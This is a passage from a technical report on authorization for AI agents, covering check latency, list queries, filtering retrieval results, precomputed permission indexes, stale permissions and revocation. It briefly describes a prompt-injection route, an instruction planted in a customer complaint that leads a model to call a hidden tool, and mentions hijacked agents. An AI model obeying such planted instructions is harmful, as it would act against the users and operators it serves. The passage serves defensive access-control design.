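Newer measurements include the software around the engine, which usually takes longer than evaluating the rules. *ARCADE* (Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte, 2026) ran Cedar as a separate service that a database contacts over HTTP. A decision took about 0.48 milliseconds with one rule, 1.62 with 10 and 1.60 with 10,000, so slicing or something like it kept the time flat beyond 10 rules. The time with 10,000 rules is about 300 times the 5 microseconds in the 2024 benchmark, and most of the difference presumably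 comes from sending, reading and answering the request. The slowest decisions varied more. The cause is unclear, because Yelisetty and colleagues attribute the variation to garbage collection in Rust, which has no garbage collector.

Distance adds network delay to the total almost millisecond for millisecond. A database query took 106 milliseconds when the connection was delayed by 100 milliseconds, and 508 milliseconds when it was delayed by 500. A company that wants fast decisions should therefore put the engine close to the gateway before tuning rules.

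At 1,000 requests a second, the service's p99 latency stayed below 15 milliseconds. At 1,200, requests began to queue and median latency jumped to 1,044 milliseconds. Beyond 1,400, more than a tenth of the requests failed. Yelisetty and colleagues suggest adding servers. If a gateway fails closed, users would see many tool calls refused during such an overload, even though no rule had changed.

Measurements from systems built for agents range even more widely. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a decision inside the gateway, including two encrypted database writes, took at most 0.03 milliseconds. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) reports a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds before each call on 10,000 simulated traces. Open Policy Agent took 6.8 milliseconds of that, and fetching context, checking consistency and writing a log took the rest. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds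 for a cloud service, excluding network time. Running the same check locally took 174 milliseconds because the software started a new Python process for each decision.

### Beside a model's step

Running the model takes 71% to 98% of an agent's total time, depending on the task and the model, according to *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026). *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) timed an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 3.75 seconds per step. A permission check at Zanzibar's p99 latency of 20 milliseconds would lengthen such a step by about 0.5%.

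The number of steps in a task varies widely. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. On average, the agent made 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes per user request. The median was 2 calls, but 1% of requests needed more than 113. Customer service agents may be closer to Alice's. In one test of FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues recorded 998 authorization calls in 128 sessions with a simulated airline, or about eight per session.

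If every tool call in an average coding request waits for one check, the checks add up as follows:

| Kind of check | Time for one | Time for 10.8 | Share of 4.3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar as a nearby service | 1.6 ms | 0.02 s | 0.01% |
| Zanzibar, at its p99 | 20 ms | 0.2 s | 0.1% |
| Cloud service in *Before the Tool Call* | 53 ms | 0.6 s | 0.2% |
| New Python process for each check | 174 ms | 1.9 s | 0.7% |
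| A language model as the guard | 1,570 ms | 17 s | 6.6% |

The last row uses the time from *SAFETY SENTRY*, in which a second model reads each step and decides whether to run it, refuse it or ask the user. This model can judge things that no rule expresses, but its delay is the only one in the table that a user would be likely to notice. Even for a request with 113 tool calls, checks at Zanzibar's p99 latency would add only 2.3 seconds.

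For one agent, the choice between 5 and 219 microseconds makes no practical difference, but it can matter to whoever runs the service for thousands of agents. At the rate that Zhu and colleagues measured, a busy agent makes a tool call about every 24 seconds. With one check per call, a Cedar service that handles 1,000 requests a second could therefore serve about 24,000 agents at once. If each call were a search with 100 results to check, the same service could serve only about 240.

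## Listing what an agent may reach

A search tool runs those 100 checks because it has to find out which of its results Alice may read. It could instead fetch the names of everything she may read and search only among those. This request is a list query, which OpenFGA calls ListObjects and SpiceDB calls LookupResources. For a user u, a relation r and an object type T, a list query is defined in terms of the check:

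```
CHECK(u, r, o)  =  yes or no
LIST(u, r, T)   =  every object o of type T for which CHECK(u, r, o) is yes
```

A check can stop as soon as it finds one path that grants access, but a list query has to follow every path, because each one may lead to objects that no other path reaches. The answer can also be long. If Alice may read 40,000 of her company's 2 million documents, a complete list has 40,000 entries.

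Checking all 2 million documents one after another would produce the right list, but it would take 100 minutes at Zanzibar's median of 3 milliseconds per check. Engines therefore use faster methods.

An MCP server has to determine which tools to show the model, and a tool such as `search_documents` has to determine which documents the model may read.

### Showing only the tools an agent may call

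OpenFGA recommends that an MCP server build its tool list with a list query on `can_call`. The model then has fewer descriptions to read and wastes fewer steps on calls that the gateway would refuse. Tool lists are usually short, so the query adds little overhead. A server with only a few tools can check each one instead of running a list query. OpenFGA's *Relationship Queries* notes that for fewer than ten checks, separate parallel requests may be faster than one batch.

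A server that filters the tool list still needs to check permissions at call time, because leaving a tool off the list changes what the model reads but not what the server accepts. A client can still send a `tools/call` request that names a hidden tool, and the model might learn that name from an earlier session or from an instruction planted in a customer's complaint. If the server checked permissions only when it built the list, the call would go through.

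The list also goes out of date. If Alice's access to a tool expires during a session, the tool may still be in the model's prompt, but a check at call time blocks the call.

Like any allow-list, the filtered list covers only tool names, so the gateway must still check each refund against the $500 limit.

### How OpenFGA builds a list

*Inside OpenFGA's Improved ListObjects Algorithm* (Johns, 2026) describes a method that starts from the user and works outwards to the objects. According to OpenFGA's configuration guide, the method is on by default in version 1.19.0.

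The server first reads the rules backwards, from the relation in the query to the user. For each relation or operator on the way, it creates a worker, which is a small process that receives items, looks up what they lead to, and passes the results on. With the document rules from the earlier example, a query for every document that Alice can view runs roughly like this:

1. The server creates workers for document viewers, document editors, folder viewers and group members, and connects them in the order that the rules require.
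2. It sends `user:alice` to every worker whose relation can name a user directly.
3. The group worker looks up Alice's groups and finds Finance. It passes `group:finance#member` to the workers for folders and documents, and also back to itself, because Finance may belong to a larger group.
4. The folder worker looks up the folders that members of Finance can view and finds the invoices folder.
5. The rule `viewer from parent` requires a different lookup, for documents whose `parent` is that folder. This one may return 10,000 invoices.
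6. The document worker combines these with the documents that Alice can view or edit by other routes, and sends the results to the caller as they arrive.

Workers pass items along in batches to reduce the number of database queries. Each worker has a queue of limited length, and when the queue is full, the workers that feed it wait. This keeps a step with a large fan-out from overloading the rest of the search.

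Workers also remove duplicates, so invoice 381 appears in the list once even if Alice can reach it both through the folder and as an editor. Removing duplicates early saves more work than removing them at the end. If ten of Alice's groups can view the invoices folder, the search needs to look up the folder's 10,000 invoices only once rather than ten times.

Duplicate removal also helps with cycles. If Finance belongs to Operations and Operations belongs to Finance, a naive search would loop forever. OpenFGA's workers skip any group they have already processed. This isn't enough to make them stop, because each worker in the cycle is still waiting for input from another. They therefore share a record of the messages still in transit, and stop when input from outside the cycle has finished and no messages remain.

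When queues are limited, every worker in a cycle can end up waiting for space in the next one's queue. NewReleases' *openfga/openfga v1.14.0* lists a fix for possible deadlocks in this algorithm. Cycles now use as much memory as they need, so a deep and wide hierarchy can no longer block the search but can use a lot of memory.

### Why "and" and "but not" have to wait

With `or`, a worker can pass on each object as soon as one side finds it. The other operators need information from both sides.

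Suppose Alice may approve an invoice only if she is its reviewer and can also view it:

```
define can_approve: reviewer and viewer
```

To check one invoice, the service needs at most two answers, and it can stop if the first is no. To list all the invoices Alice can approve, Johns's pipeline finishes both sides before comparing them. If she reviews 12 invoices and can view 40,000 documents, the search may process 40,000 entries to return at most 12. Version 1.14.0 also added shortcuts that reduce this work in some cases. Developers who know their data can avoid most of it by having the application list the 12 invoices Alice reviews and then check whether she can view each one.

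For `viewer but not blocked`, the pipeline holds back documents from the `viewer` side until it has the complete set from the `blocked` side. Otherwise, it could send invoice 381 to the caller before finding the block. Once the `blocked` set is complete, the pipeline can filter the `viewer` documents as they arrive and send those that aren't blocked.

Auth0 reports in *What's new* that a new list algorithm, deployed on its hosted service in April 2026, improved p99 latency by a factor of two on average, but it doesn't give the latencies themselves. Auth0 also raised the maximum length of a list from 1,000 to 10,000 objects, and the rate limit for enterprise customers from 5 to 20 list requests a second. The new rate limit is still low for agents. If each agent made a tool call about every 24 seconds, as in the coding data from Zhu and colleagues, and each call needed a list query, about 480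 agents would reach the limit.

### Four ways to filter a document search

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The software often uses a vector database, which represents each passage as a list of numbers and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question.

The permission filter has to run before the model receives the text. Auth0 warns against giving retrieved documents to the model and then checking permissions on its output, because by then the model has received text that the user isn't allowed to read. An agent could also repeat that text later in an email or in the arguments of another tool call.

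Four methods can keep documents out of the prompt when the user isn't allowed to read them. The table shows how much work each one takes if Alice's agent needs the 50 most relevant documents that she may read. The calculation assumes that she can read 2% of the company's documents and that access is unrelated to relevance.

| Method | Work for Alice's search | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List first, then search | one list of 40,000 documents | the list may be cut short |
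| Search first, then check each hit | about 2,500 checks in a row | slow when few hits are readable |
| Fetch extra candidates and check in batches | about 2,500 checks in 50 requests | too few results if the tool fetches too few candidates |
| Turn the policy into a database filter | one filtered search | the database must hold the facts that the policy uses |

#### List first, then search

The tool fetches the IDs of the documents that Alice may read and passes them to the database, which searches only those documents. In Auth0's example, an expense report agent searches only the reports that the manager using it may read. AuthZed's *Access Control in RAG with Pinecone and SpiceDB* describes the same method with LookupResources and calls it pre-filtering.

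Filtering a search by a list of permitted object IDs works well when the list is short. OpenFGA's *Search With Permissions* suggests it for users who can reach about 1,000 objects that make up a small share of the total. With 40,000 permitted documents and 36-character IDs, each search would need a filter of about 1.4 megabytes.

A shortened list is a bigger problem than a long one. By default, OpenFGA returns at most 1,000 objects, which is 2.5% of what Alice may read. If those 1,000 are selected without regard to her question, they will include on average only about one of her 50 most relevant documents. The database will still return 50 documents, all of which she may read, so nothing in the results shows that the search left out most of her documents. Sorting fails in the same way, because the newest invoice in a partial list may not be the newest one Alice can read.

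#### Search first, then check each hit

The tool can instead search all 2 million documents and check the hits in order of relevance until it has found 50 that Alice may read. If a share s of the hits is readable, it needs 50/s candidates on average:

```
50 / 0.02 = 2,500
```

At 3 milliseconds per check, 2,500 checks in a row take 7.5 seconds. Checking each search result suits collections that are mostly open to the user. OpenFGA gives the example of Twitter, where most profiles are public, so most results pass the check.

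#### Fetch extra candidates and check in batches

Batching the checks shortens the wait. OpenFGA accepts 50 checks per request by default, and its client libraries send up to ten requests at a time, so the 2,500 checks would need 50 requests in five rounds. Each round lasts as long as its slowest check. With latencies like Zanzibar's, that might be close to 100 milliseconds, so Alice would wait about half a second. The service still has to run every check, though, so one that can handle 10,000 checks a second could support only four such searches a second.

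The tool also has to decide how many candidates to fetch. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* suggests two to three times the number of documents needed, which for 50 documents is at most 150 candidates:

| Share of hits that Alice may read | Candidates needed for 50 readable hits | Readable hits among 150 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63 | 120 |
| 50% | 100 | 75 |
| 20% | 250 | 30 |
| 2% | 2,500 | 3 |

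OpenFGA's advice therefore works if Alice can read at least a third of the hits, but if she can read only 2%, it would leave her with three documents. By default, the search vendor Mixpeek fetches twice as many hits as needed, and it warns in its documentation that this factor is fixed.

The 2,500 figure is only an average. If access is unrelated to relevance, a search with 2,500 candidates will find fewer than 50 readable documents almost half the time, and finding 50 in 95% of searches takes about 3,100 candidates. A better design fetches candidates in pages, checks each page and stops when it has enough readable documents. It still needs an upper limit, and if it reaches that limit it should tell the model that the search was incomplete.

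In practice, access and relevance are often related. Alice works in Finance and mostly searches for invoices, many of which Finance can read. If 40% of her hits are readable, 125 candidates are enough on average. If she searches for something that another department keeps private, such as a planned reorganisation, the first several thousand hits may all be unreadable. A company should therefore measure the readable share on real searches before it decides how many candidates to retrieve.

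#### Turn the policy into a database filter

A policy engine can also produce a condition that the database applies during the search. The engine knows the facts about Alice but not yet about any document, so it fills in her facts and leaves the rest of the rule as a condition. Programmers call this partial evaluation. Here is a simple example:

```
rule:     permit reading if the document's department is one of the user's
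          departments and the document is not restricted
known:    Alice's departments = {Finance}
filter:   department = 'Finance' AND restricted = false
```

Cerbos offers this for RAG. An application sends it the user's details and gets back a query plan, which the application converts into a filter for its vector database. The database then returns only documents that the policy allows, so the application doesn't need to check them afterwards.

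The speed depends on having the right fields in the database. Every entry needs correct `department` and `restricted` values, and someone has to update them when a document moves. Rules that follow folders and nested groups are harder to convert. The application could look up Alice's groups first and store on each document the groups that may read it, but that would copy part of the permission graph into the database.

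The conversion can also change what a rule means. In SQL, a document with no `restricted` value fails the condition `restricted = false`, so the search omits it. In MongoDB, a filter for documents whose `restricted` field is not equal to true also matches documents without that field. An unlabelled document would then reach the model, much as a Cedar `forbid` policy can fail to block a request when an attribute is missing.

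#### Combining the methods

The hardest case for a relationship-based service is a user like Alice, who can read many documents but only a small share of the total. OpenFGA compares this case to Google Drive and recommends building an index in advance. It also suggests two ways to narrow the search without an index.

The first option is to filter by a simple field the database already stores, such as the customer organisation the user belongs to. This duplicates a little of the authorization logic, but it takes almost no computation and can remove most of the documents the user isn't allowed to read.

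The second option is to list folders instead of documents. If Alice's 40,000 documents are in 200 folders, the list has 200 entries, well within OpenFGA's limit. The tool searches those folders, then checks Alice's permission on each result in case a document is blocked individually. This search misses documents that colleagues shared with Alice individually, so the tool would need a second search for those.

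### What users have reported

Few companies have published performance figures for their list queries. OpenFGA's *Openlane Case Study* describes a company that makes compliance software. The company first used ListObjects, and requests with large results took up to about 8 seconds. It then switched to fetching more candidates than a page needs from its PostgreSQL database, up to 1,000 for pages of at most 100, and checking them in a batch. At the page sizes it expects, these requests now take well under a second.

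The improvement is large, but the study doesn't report how many objects or tuples Openlane had, what share of them its users could read, or which version of OpenFGA it used. The new list algorithm might have reduced the 8 seconds. That figure also exceeds OpenFGA's default limit of 3 seconds for a list query, so Openlane must have either raised the limit or needed more than one query per request. Openlane's new method can fill a page if users can read at least a tenth of the candidates. Alice can read 2%, so 1,000 candidates would yield about 20 documents.

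In a support discussion, a SpiceDB user reported a more severe case while testing a very large schema with about 400 million tuples on a modest database server. With checks and queries for who can access an object, p99 latency stayed below 10 milliseconds and the cache worked very well. When about 10% of the requests were LookupResources queries, the cache became almost useless, the database was overwhelmed and nearly every request timed out.

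Each of those list queries returned only one item, but the intermediate steps produced many more, which SpiceDB also caches. A SpiceDB developer thought these results had probably pushed everything else out of the shared cache, so ordinary checks had to go back to the database, and suggested trying more memory. This was a single test with an unusual schema, and nobody in the discussion confirmed the explanation. Still, the test shows that the number of items a list query returns is a poor guide to how much work it takes, and that list queries can slow down the checks that every tool call depends on.

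OpenFGA's guide to running the service in production describes a similar risk and recommends limiting how many database reads one list query can make at once. The default limit is about 4.3 billion, which is effectively no limit. A company whose gateway fails closed has good reason to set a lower limit or run list queries on separate servers, because a list query that overloaded the permission service would block every agent's work.

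### Lists that stop early

An OpenFGA list query ends when it has searched everything, reached the maximum number of results (1,000 by default), or reached its time limit (3 seconds by default). An administrator can raise both limits, or remove the result limit by setting it to zero.

OpenFGA also has a streaming version, which sends objects as it finds them. In the original design document, OpenFGA's *listObjects api* (2022), the stream also stopped at the maximum number of results. According to OpenFGA's current guide, only the time limit now applies. To receive all 40,000 of Alice's documents within 3 seconds, the caller would need to get more than 13,000 a second.

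Users have complained that they can't tell a complete list from a partial one. Some would rather get an error, and one took the missing results for a bug. *feat* (KTS-o7, 2025), a proposed change to OpenFGA's code, says that partial results come back without warning and proposes returning a token whenever more may remain. The caller would send the token back to get the next part of the list.

The complaint still appears to be valid. The proposal was open in March 2026, and OpenFGA's *ListObjectsResponse* has a single field, for the objects, in version 0.7.3 of the Go library. Auth0's documentation says a list query returns whatever it finds within 3 seconds and doesn't mention any sign that the list is incomplete. A caller can therefore only guess whether a list is complete. A list of exactly 1,000 objects, or one that took almost exactly 3 seconds, is probably partial.

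The proposed token would help, but it stores the objects the server has already returned rather than the point where the search stopped. The server therefore has to repeat the search for each part of the list and skip the objects it has already sent. If time runs out before the repeated search finds anything new, the submitted code returns no token, and the caller treats the list as complete.

Bugs can also make lists incomplete. OSV's vulnerability entry *CVE-2023-35930* (2023) describes a bug in SpiceDB 1.22.0 that could make LookupResources return partial results. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65111* (2025) describes a later bug that could make LookupResources miss objects when both sides of an `or` in the schema refer to the same relation in a particular way. SpiceDB's other queries, including checks, still gave correct answers. Go's vulnerability database lists version 1.47.1 as the fix.

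### When a missing entry does harm

How much a missing entry matters depends on how the caller uses the list. Corgea's copy of the 2023 advisory, *SpiceDB's LookupResources may return partial results*, distinguishes a list of resources to allow from a list of resources to ban. Someone loses access they should have if an entry is missing from the allow list, but gains access they should not have if it is missing from the ban list. The advisory adds that applications should use checks, not LookupResources, to control access.

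The same reasoning applies to an agent's lists:

| Use of the list | Effect of a missing entry |
|---|---|
| Show the agent its tools | the agent can't do part of its job |
| Choose documents for the model to read | the answer may leave something out |
| Remove documents that Alice is blocked from reading | the model reads a blocked document |
| Find everything a hijacked agent could have read | the company underestimates the leak |
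| Remove an agent's access one object at a time | the agent keeps some of its access |

The first two are safe because they reveal nothing. They resemble a missing permit under default deny, though a missing document is harder to notice than a missing tool. An agent that can't find a file may report that it doesn't exist. This can lead to a wrong action when the agent is checking for a reason not to act. Suppose Alice's agent searches for earlier refunds on order 12345 before it pays a new one. If a partial list hides the record of last week's refund, the agent may pay the customer twice. A tool that looks for such records should query the refund service by order number.

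The safe way to exclude blocked documents is to check each candidate against a relation that accounts for the block, such as `viewer but not blocked`. A tool that instead subtracts a fetched list of blocked documents from the search results will show the user any blocked document in those results that is missing from the list.

An audit can also start from an object, such as the payroll file, and list everyone who can read it. That list may be incomplete too, because OpenFGA's query for users has the same default limits of 3 seconds and 1,000 results. Reading the stored tuples isn't enough either, because they don't include access that comes from the rules, such as an editor's right to view.

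An auditor who needs a complete answer can check every document. For 2 million documents, this takes 40,000 requests of 50 checks each, or about 33 minutes at 1,000 checks a second. Permissions may change during that time, so the auditor should record when each check ran. Each check returns yes, no or an error, so the auditor can see which documents still need an answer.

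## Permissions computed in advance and the risk of stale answers

An auditor can spend half an hour checking every document, but Alice's agent needs its answer before the next search. A permission index, a table of permissions computed in advance, can provide it in time. The service follows the graph when somebody adds or deletes a tuple, so a query only has to look up rows. This works well when queries far outnumber changes, as they did at Google, where Pang and colleagues recorded peaks of about 4.2 million checks a second but only 25,000 writes. But each change takes more work, and an answer can be out of date.

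### Leopard's two families of sets

Leopard, the index that Zanzibar uses for deeply or widely nested groups, stores two families of sets:

```
MEMBER2GROUP(u)  =  the groups that user u belongs to directly
GROUP2GROUP(g)   =  the groups inside group g, at any depth
```

User u is a member of group g if the two sets have at least one group in common:

```
MEMBER2GROUP(u) ∩ GROUP2GROUP(g) ≠ ∅
```

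The test finds direct members of g only if GROUP2GROUP(g) also includes g itself.

Suppose the group `all-staff` contains Operations and Sales, and Operations contains Finance. Alice belongs directly to Finance and to the office first-aiders:

```
MEMBER2GROUP(alice)     =  {finance, first-aiders}
GROUP2GROUP(all-staff)  =  {all-staff, finance, operations, sales}
in common               =  {finance}
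```

Alice is therefore a member of `all-staff`. A recursive check would have had to go through Operations to reach Finance, but Leopard had already added Finance to the set for `all-staff`.

Leopard stores each set as an ordered list of numbers, in a structure that lets it jump to a given number without reading all the earlier ones. To compare two sets, it can take each entry in the shorter list and jump to where that entry would be in the longer one, so the number of jumps depends on the smaller set. If `all-staff` contained 1,110 groups, checking Alice's two memberships would still take only about two jumps. At Google, Leopard's median response time was less than 150 microseconds, and 99% of responses took less than a millisecond.

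Leopard builds its main index offline from a snapshot of the tuples. It keeps later changes in a separate layer, each with a timestamp, and merges them into the result when a query arrives. It can therefore answer as of a particular time, even though it did most of the computation earlier.

### What one change costs

According to Pang and colleagues, adding or deleting one tuple can cause tens of thousands of changes to the index. Engineers call this write amplification. If an administrator puts one group inside another, Leopard may have to connect every group below the link to every group above it:

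```
new entries  ≤  (groups above, counting the outer group)
              × (groups below, counting the inner group)
```

Suppose the company buys a firm whose top group contains 1,110 other groups, and puts that top group inside a group that has nine groups above it. The single tuple linking the two can add as many as 10 × 1,111 = 11,110 entries.

Keeping people and groups in separate families greatly reduces the number of entries that one tuple can add. If each of the firm's 1,111 groups had 20 members of its own, a table listing every person in every group would gain up to 222,200 rows from the same tuple. When one person joins a group, Leopard adds one entry to MEMBER2GROUP, however many groups lie above that group.

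### Materialize and the FGA Permissions Index

Two companies sell indexes based on this idea. AuthZed Materialize is inspired by Leopard and is in early access for customers of AuthZed's dedicated hosting. A customer lists the permissions to compute in advance. Materialize can then use the precomputed results to speed up SpiceDB's checks and list queries, or stream them to the customer's database. There, one table connects members to sets, and another connects sets to larger sets or to documents.

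Auth0 (2026) introduced its FGA Permissions Index on 30 April 2026, as a developer preview, and moved it to Early Access on 17 September. It flattens permissions further, into rows that connect a user directly to an object, and streams them to the customer. A search for Alice's newest invoices then needs only a plain join, shown here in simplified SQL:

```
SELECT documents.*
FROM documents JOIN permissions ON permissions.object_id = documents.id
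WHERE permissions.subject_id = 'alice'
  AND permissions.relation = 'can_view'
ORDER BY documents.date DESC
```

The database filters and sorts in one step, so the result doesn't depend on a list that may have stopped at 1,000 objects.

Auth0 demonstrates the flattening with a folder of four documents. One tuple that lets a user called Anne view the folder produces four events, one per document. Applied to Alice's company, the two table formats imply roughly these numbers of changed rows:

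| Change | Materialize | FGA Permissions Index |
|---|---|---|
| Share a folder of 10,000 invoices with Finance, which has 50 members | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Add one invoice to the folder | 1 | 50 |
| Remove one person from Finance | 1 | 10,000 |

Auth0's format makes the query simpler, but when a clerk leaves, some of the clerk's old access remains until the customer's software has deleted all 10,000 rows.

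Those rows also cost money. Auth0 includes 10 million events with an enterprise subscription, and 250 people who can each read 40,000 documents would use all of them. Each insertion or deletion counts as an event, so if a clerk leaves Finance and later rejoins, the company uses another 20,000 events even though the table ends up the same.

The documented limits affect agents in particular. According to Auth0's *FGA Permissions Index*, the index can't compute a permission that depends on conditions or contextual tuples. OpenFGA's models for agents use both, for example to grant access for one hour or to tie a task to the agent carrying it out. AuthZed's *Limitations* rules out expiring relationships. A company that gives its agents temporary grants may therefore have to leave those grants out of the index.

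Changes to the rules can also invalidate an index. With Materialize, some schema changes make all computed permissions stale until the customer loads a new set, which can take many hours for large datasets. AuthZed also warns that a bug in Materialize could require the same reload, so customers need to be able to do one at any time.

### How much delay and how much storage

Neither company publishes a measured delay. Auth0 describes it as "typically seconds", and AuthZed says only that applications must tolerate some lag.

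In *Solving Fine-Grained Authorization by Turning the Problem on its Head*, Ryzhyk (2025), a co-founder of Feldera, describes building a permission index on the company's database engine. On one laptop, with 1,000 users, 100 groups and 100,000 files, the index processed 115,000 changes to the graph per second. This suggests computing the changes need not be the bottleneck, but the measurement doesn't include the time to send them to a customer's database.

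Storage is harder to keep down. If a million users can all read a million public files, an index with a row for each user-file pair has 10¹² rows, which take up 16 terabytes even if each row holds only two eight-byte identifiers. Ryzhyk suggests computing rows only for users who are signed in. This would presumably save less at a company where most employees have an agent that works around the clock.

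Auth0 justifies its index partly by claiming that an agent doing retrieval-augmented generation "does 100x more searches than a human", but its announcement cites no measurement. The TraceLab data on coding agents can't confirm or refute the figure, because it counts tool calls of every kind and doesn't compare agents with people doing the same work. An index would be useful even if the figure were wrong, because list queries for a user with Alice's permissions are slow at human search rates too.

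### The new enemy problem

Old answers can expose information that nobody ever meant to share. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem and give two examples.

In the first, Alice removes Bob from a folder. She then asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder, where they inherit its permissions. Bob should not see them, but he will if a check combines the folder's old list of viewers with the documents' new location.

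In the second example, Alice removes Bob's access to a single document and then asks Charlie to add new text to it. If a check uses the old permissions, Bob can read text that Charlie wrote after Bob lost access.

Zanzibar prevents the first case by giving every change a timestamp that respects the order of events, and by evaluating each check against the data as it stood at one moment. No single moment gives Bob access to the new documents:

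| Data used for the check | Bob can view the folder | Documents are in the folder | Bob sees the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Bob's removal | yes | no | no |
| Between the removal and the move | no | no | no |
| After the move | no | yes | no |
| Old viewers mixed with the new location | yes | yes | yes |

This doesn't help with the second example, because the text is in the application's own database and Zanzibar can't detect when it changed. The application therefore requests a token, called a zookie, from Zanzibar when it saves the new text. The token encodes a time later than all earlier permission changes, and the application stores it with the text. When somebody wants to read the document, the application sends the token with the check, and Zanzibar must use data at least as fresh as the token, so the data includes Bob's removal.

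### Why the token sets only a minimum freshness

Because the token sets only a minimum timestamp, Zanzibar can use newer data and safely round timestamps up so that more checks share cached results. With ten-second steps, checks that require data from 14:00:03 and 14:00:07 can both use data from 14:00:10. Rounding down to 14:00:00 would break the guarantee. If 14:00:10 is still in the future, the database read waits until then.

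SpiceDB has an equivalent, called a ZedToken, but it only helps if applications send it. By default, SpiceDB answers from a recent snapshot. How long a change can stay invisible depends mainly on an interval that defaults to five seconds, according to AuthZed's *Read-After-Write Consistency*. AuthZed warns that an application that never sends a token is exposed to the new enemy problem during that time. The `fully_consistent` setting makes SpiceDB use the latest data, but SpiceDB then uses its cache much less and puts more load on the database.

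OpenFGA has no such token, although its guide *Query Consistency Modes* mentions that the project is considering one. OpenFGA's cache is off by default, and without it every query is strongly consistent. If an administrator turns the cache on, callers can skip it for individual queries. The guide recommends skipping the cache only when a document's permissions have changed recently, but its sample code reverses the two cases and uses the cache for the recently changed document.

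### When access ends in the middle of a task

Suppose Alice's agent is working through a batch of invoices. At 14:00 she moves to another department and an administrator removes her from Finance, so the agent's next step should fail.

Storing a token with each invoice doesn't guarantee that a check will reflect Alice's removal from Finance. If invoice 381 last changed on Monday, its token requires data no older than Monday's. A check at 14:00:03 can satisfy that with data from 13:59:58, when Alice was still in Finance. The gateway must instead require data at least as recent as her removal. AuthZed suggests updating a resource's token whenever its permissions change, but removing Alice would then mean updating the tokens for 10,000 invoices. For important actions, it is simpler for the gateway to request the latest data.

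The harm depends on how fast the agent works. If v is its number of calls per second and T is how long an old permission remains usable, in seconds, the agent can make about v × T calls after it has lost access. The table compares an agent that works at the average pace in the TraceLab data with a program that makes 100 calls a second:

| How long the old permission works | One call every 24 seconds | 100 calls a second |
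|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds: SpiceDB's default interval | 0.2 | 500 |
| 15 seconds: a strict limit on an index's age | 0.6 | 1,500 |
| 300 seconds: a loose limit on an index's age | 12.5 | 30,000 |
| 15 minutes: the credentials in AWS's design | 37.5 | 90,000 |

Both limits on an index's age are examples from Auth0's guide.

In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated a fast agent whose credentials had been revoked. When credentials lasted 60 seconds, the agent made 6,000 unauthorised calls. Notifying every agent of the revocation at once reduced this to 500, which were made in the five seconds before the message arrived. Limiting the credential to 50 operations reduced it to 50, however fast the agent ran. Parakhin concludes that credentials should be limited by the number of operations.

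The conclusion doesn't hold for slow agents. If an agent makes one call every 24 seconds, a 60-second credential allows two or three more calls, while a 50-operation credential can stay valid for 20 minutes. The operation limit is stricter than the time limit only when the agent makes more than 50/60, or about 0.8, calls per second. A credential should have both limits and expire when it reaches either one.

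### What revocation cannot undo

Even an immediate revocation may come too late for work already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels a task, revokes its token and detects that its process has exited, but another program can still act on a message that the task had already placed in a queue. For Alice's agent, that message could be a refund queued at 13:59 and paid at 14:05.

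Zhu and Wang propose putting a "fence" at each service that can complete an action, so that the service refuses work that depends on the withdrawn authority. In their tests, a late action went through when the system only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority at its source, but adding a fence stopped it. If the system can't establish whether any work remains, it reports the result of the shutdown as indeterminate rather than successful.

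The fence must not stop other people's work. If Bob has separately authorised the same shared agent, his tasks should continue. Zhu and Wang allow this only if the system explicitly reassigns the work to Bob's authority, since Alice's old permission could otherwise remain in effect unnoticed.

Information is harder to take back than a refund because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, revocation can't recall what a recipient has already received. If the agent read a supplier contract at 13:58, the text is still in its conversation at 14:01. A fresh check on `send_email` won't stop it from passing on the terms if Alice is still allowed to send email. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, asks what should happen to results derived from such data and argues that Zanzibar-style systems were not designed to handle this. For confidential files, the safest course is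 to stop the task and discard the conversation and any drafts.

### The permit that should be gone

Default deny doesn't help during a delay. The deleted permission is still in the data, so the engine finds it and allows the request. Every rule works as intended, but the result is wrong:

| Change that the engine can't see yet | Decision on the old data | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Alice joins Finance | deny | she complains or tries again |
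| Alice leaves Finance | allow | nobody notices |
| An administrator blocks Alice | allow | nobody notices |
| An administrator lifts the block | deny | she complains or tries again |

A delayed revocation is the kind of silent mistake that worried Saltzer and Schroeder.

An index in the customer's own database can also stay out of date indefinitely. Auth0's stream supplies a bookmark with each event so that the customer's software can resume after a crash. If the software saves the bookmark before it has stored the event, a crash in between makes it skip that event. A skipped insertion leaves somebody without access they should have, while a skipped deletion leaves Alice's old row in place until somebody rebuilds the table. The software should save the event and its bookmark in one transaction.

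A broken connection can be just as hard to spot. The age of an index is the current time minus the latest timestamp received from the stream. If the software calculates the age only when an event arrives, a dead connection freezes it at a few seconds while the data grows older. Auth0 advises calculating the age on every request. When the index is too old or its age is unknown, the application can fall back on ordinary checks or fail closed. Auth0 also suggests showing a warning next to the results, which may be enough for a person but is a poor safeguard for an agent, since the agent may ignore it.

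### Fresh checks, short grants and candidate lists

The three main remedies cover different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A check against the latest data before each action | new actions under a revoked permission | queued work and text already read |
| Grants that expire quickly | old permissions that nobody deletes | actions before the expiry |
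| An index that only finds candidates, with a check on each | reading documents from stale rows | recently shared documents that the index lacks |

A fresh permission check is the best default for any action that changes data or spends money, and it usually adds milliseconds to a step that takes the model several seconds. AuthZed's *Consistency is the key to performance and safety* argues that only some requests need this level of consistency. Its example of one that does is a removed user's attempt to delete a document, which must fail. A gateway could check `issue_refund` against the latest data but use data a few seconds old to list the available tools.

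Short grants still help when revocation fails, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a token can outlast its task or expire in the middle of it. The paper also warns that asking people to reauthorise too often tires them and leads them to grant broad approvals that the system remembers. A system can avoid many of these prompts by renewing a grant automatically, as long as it first checks that the user still has the permission and the task is still open.

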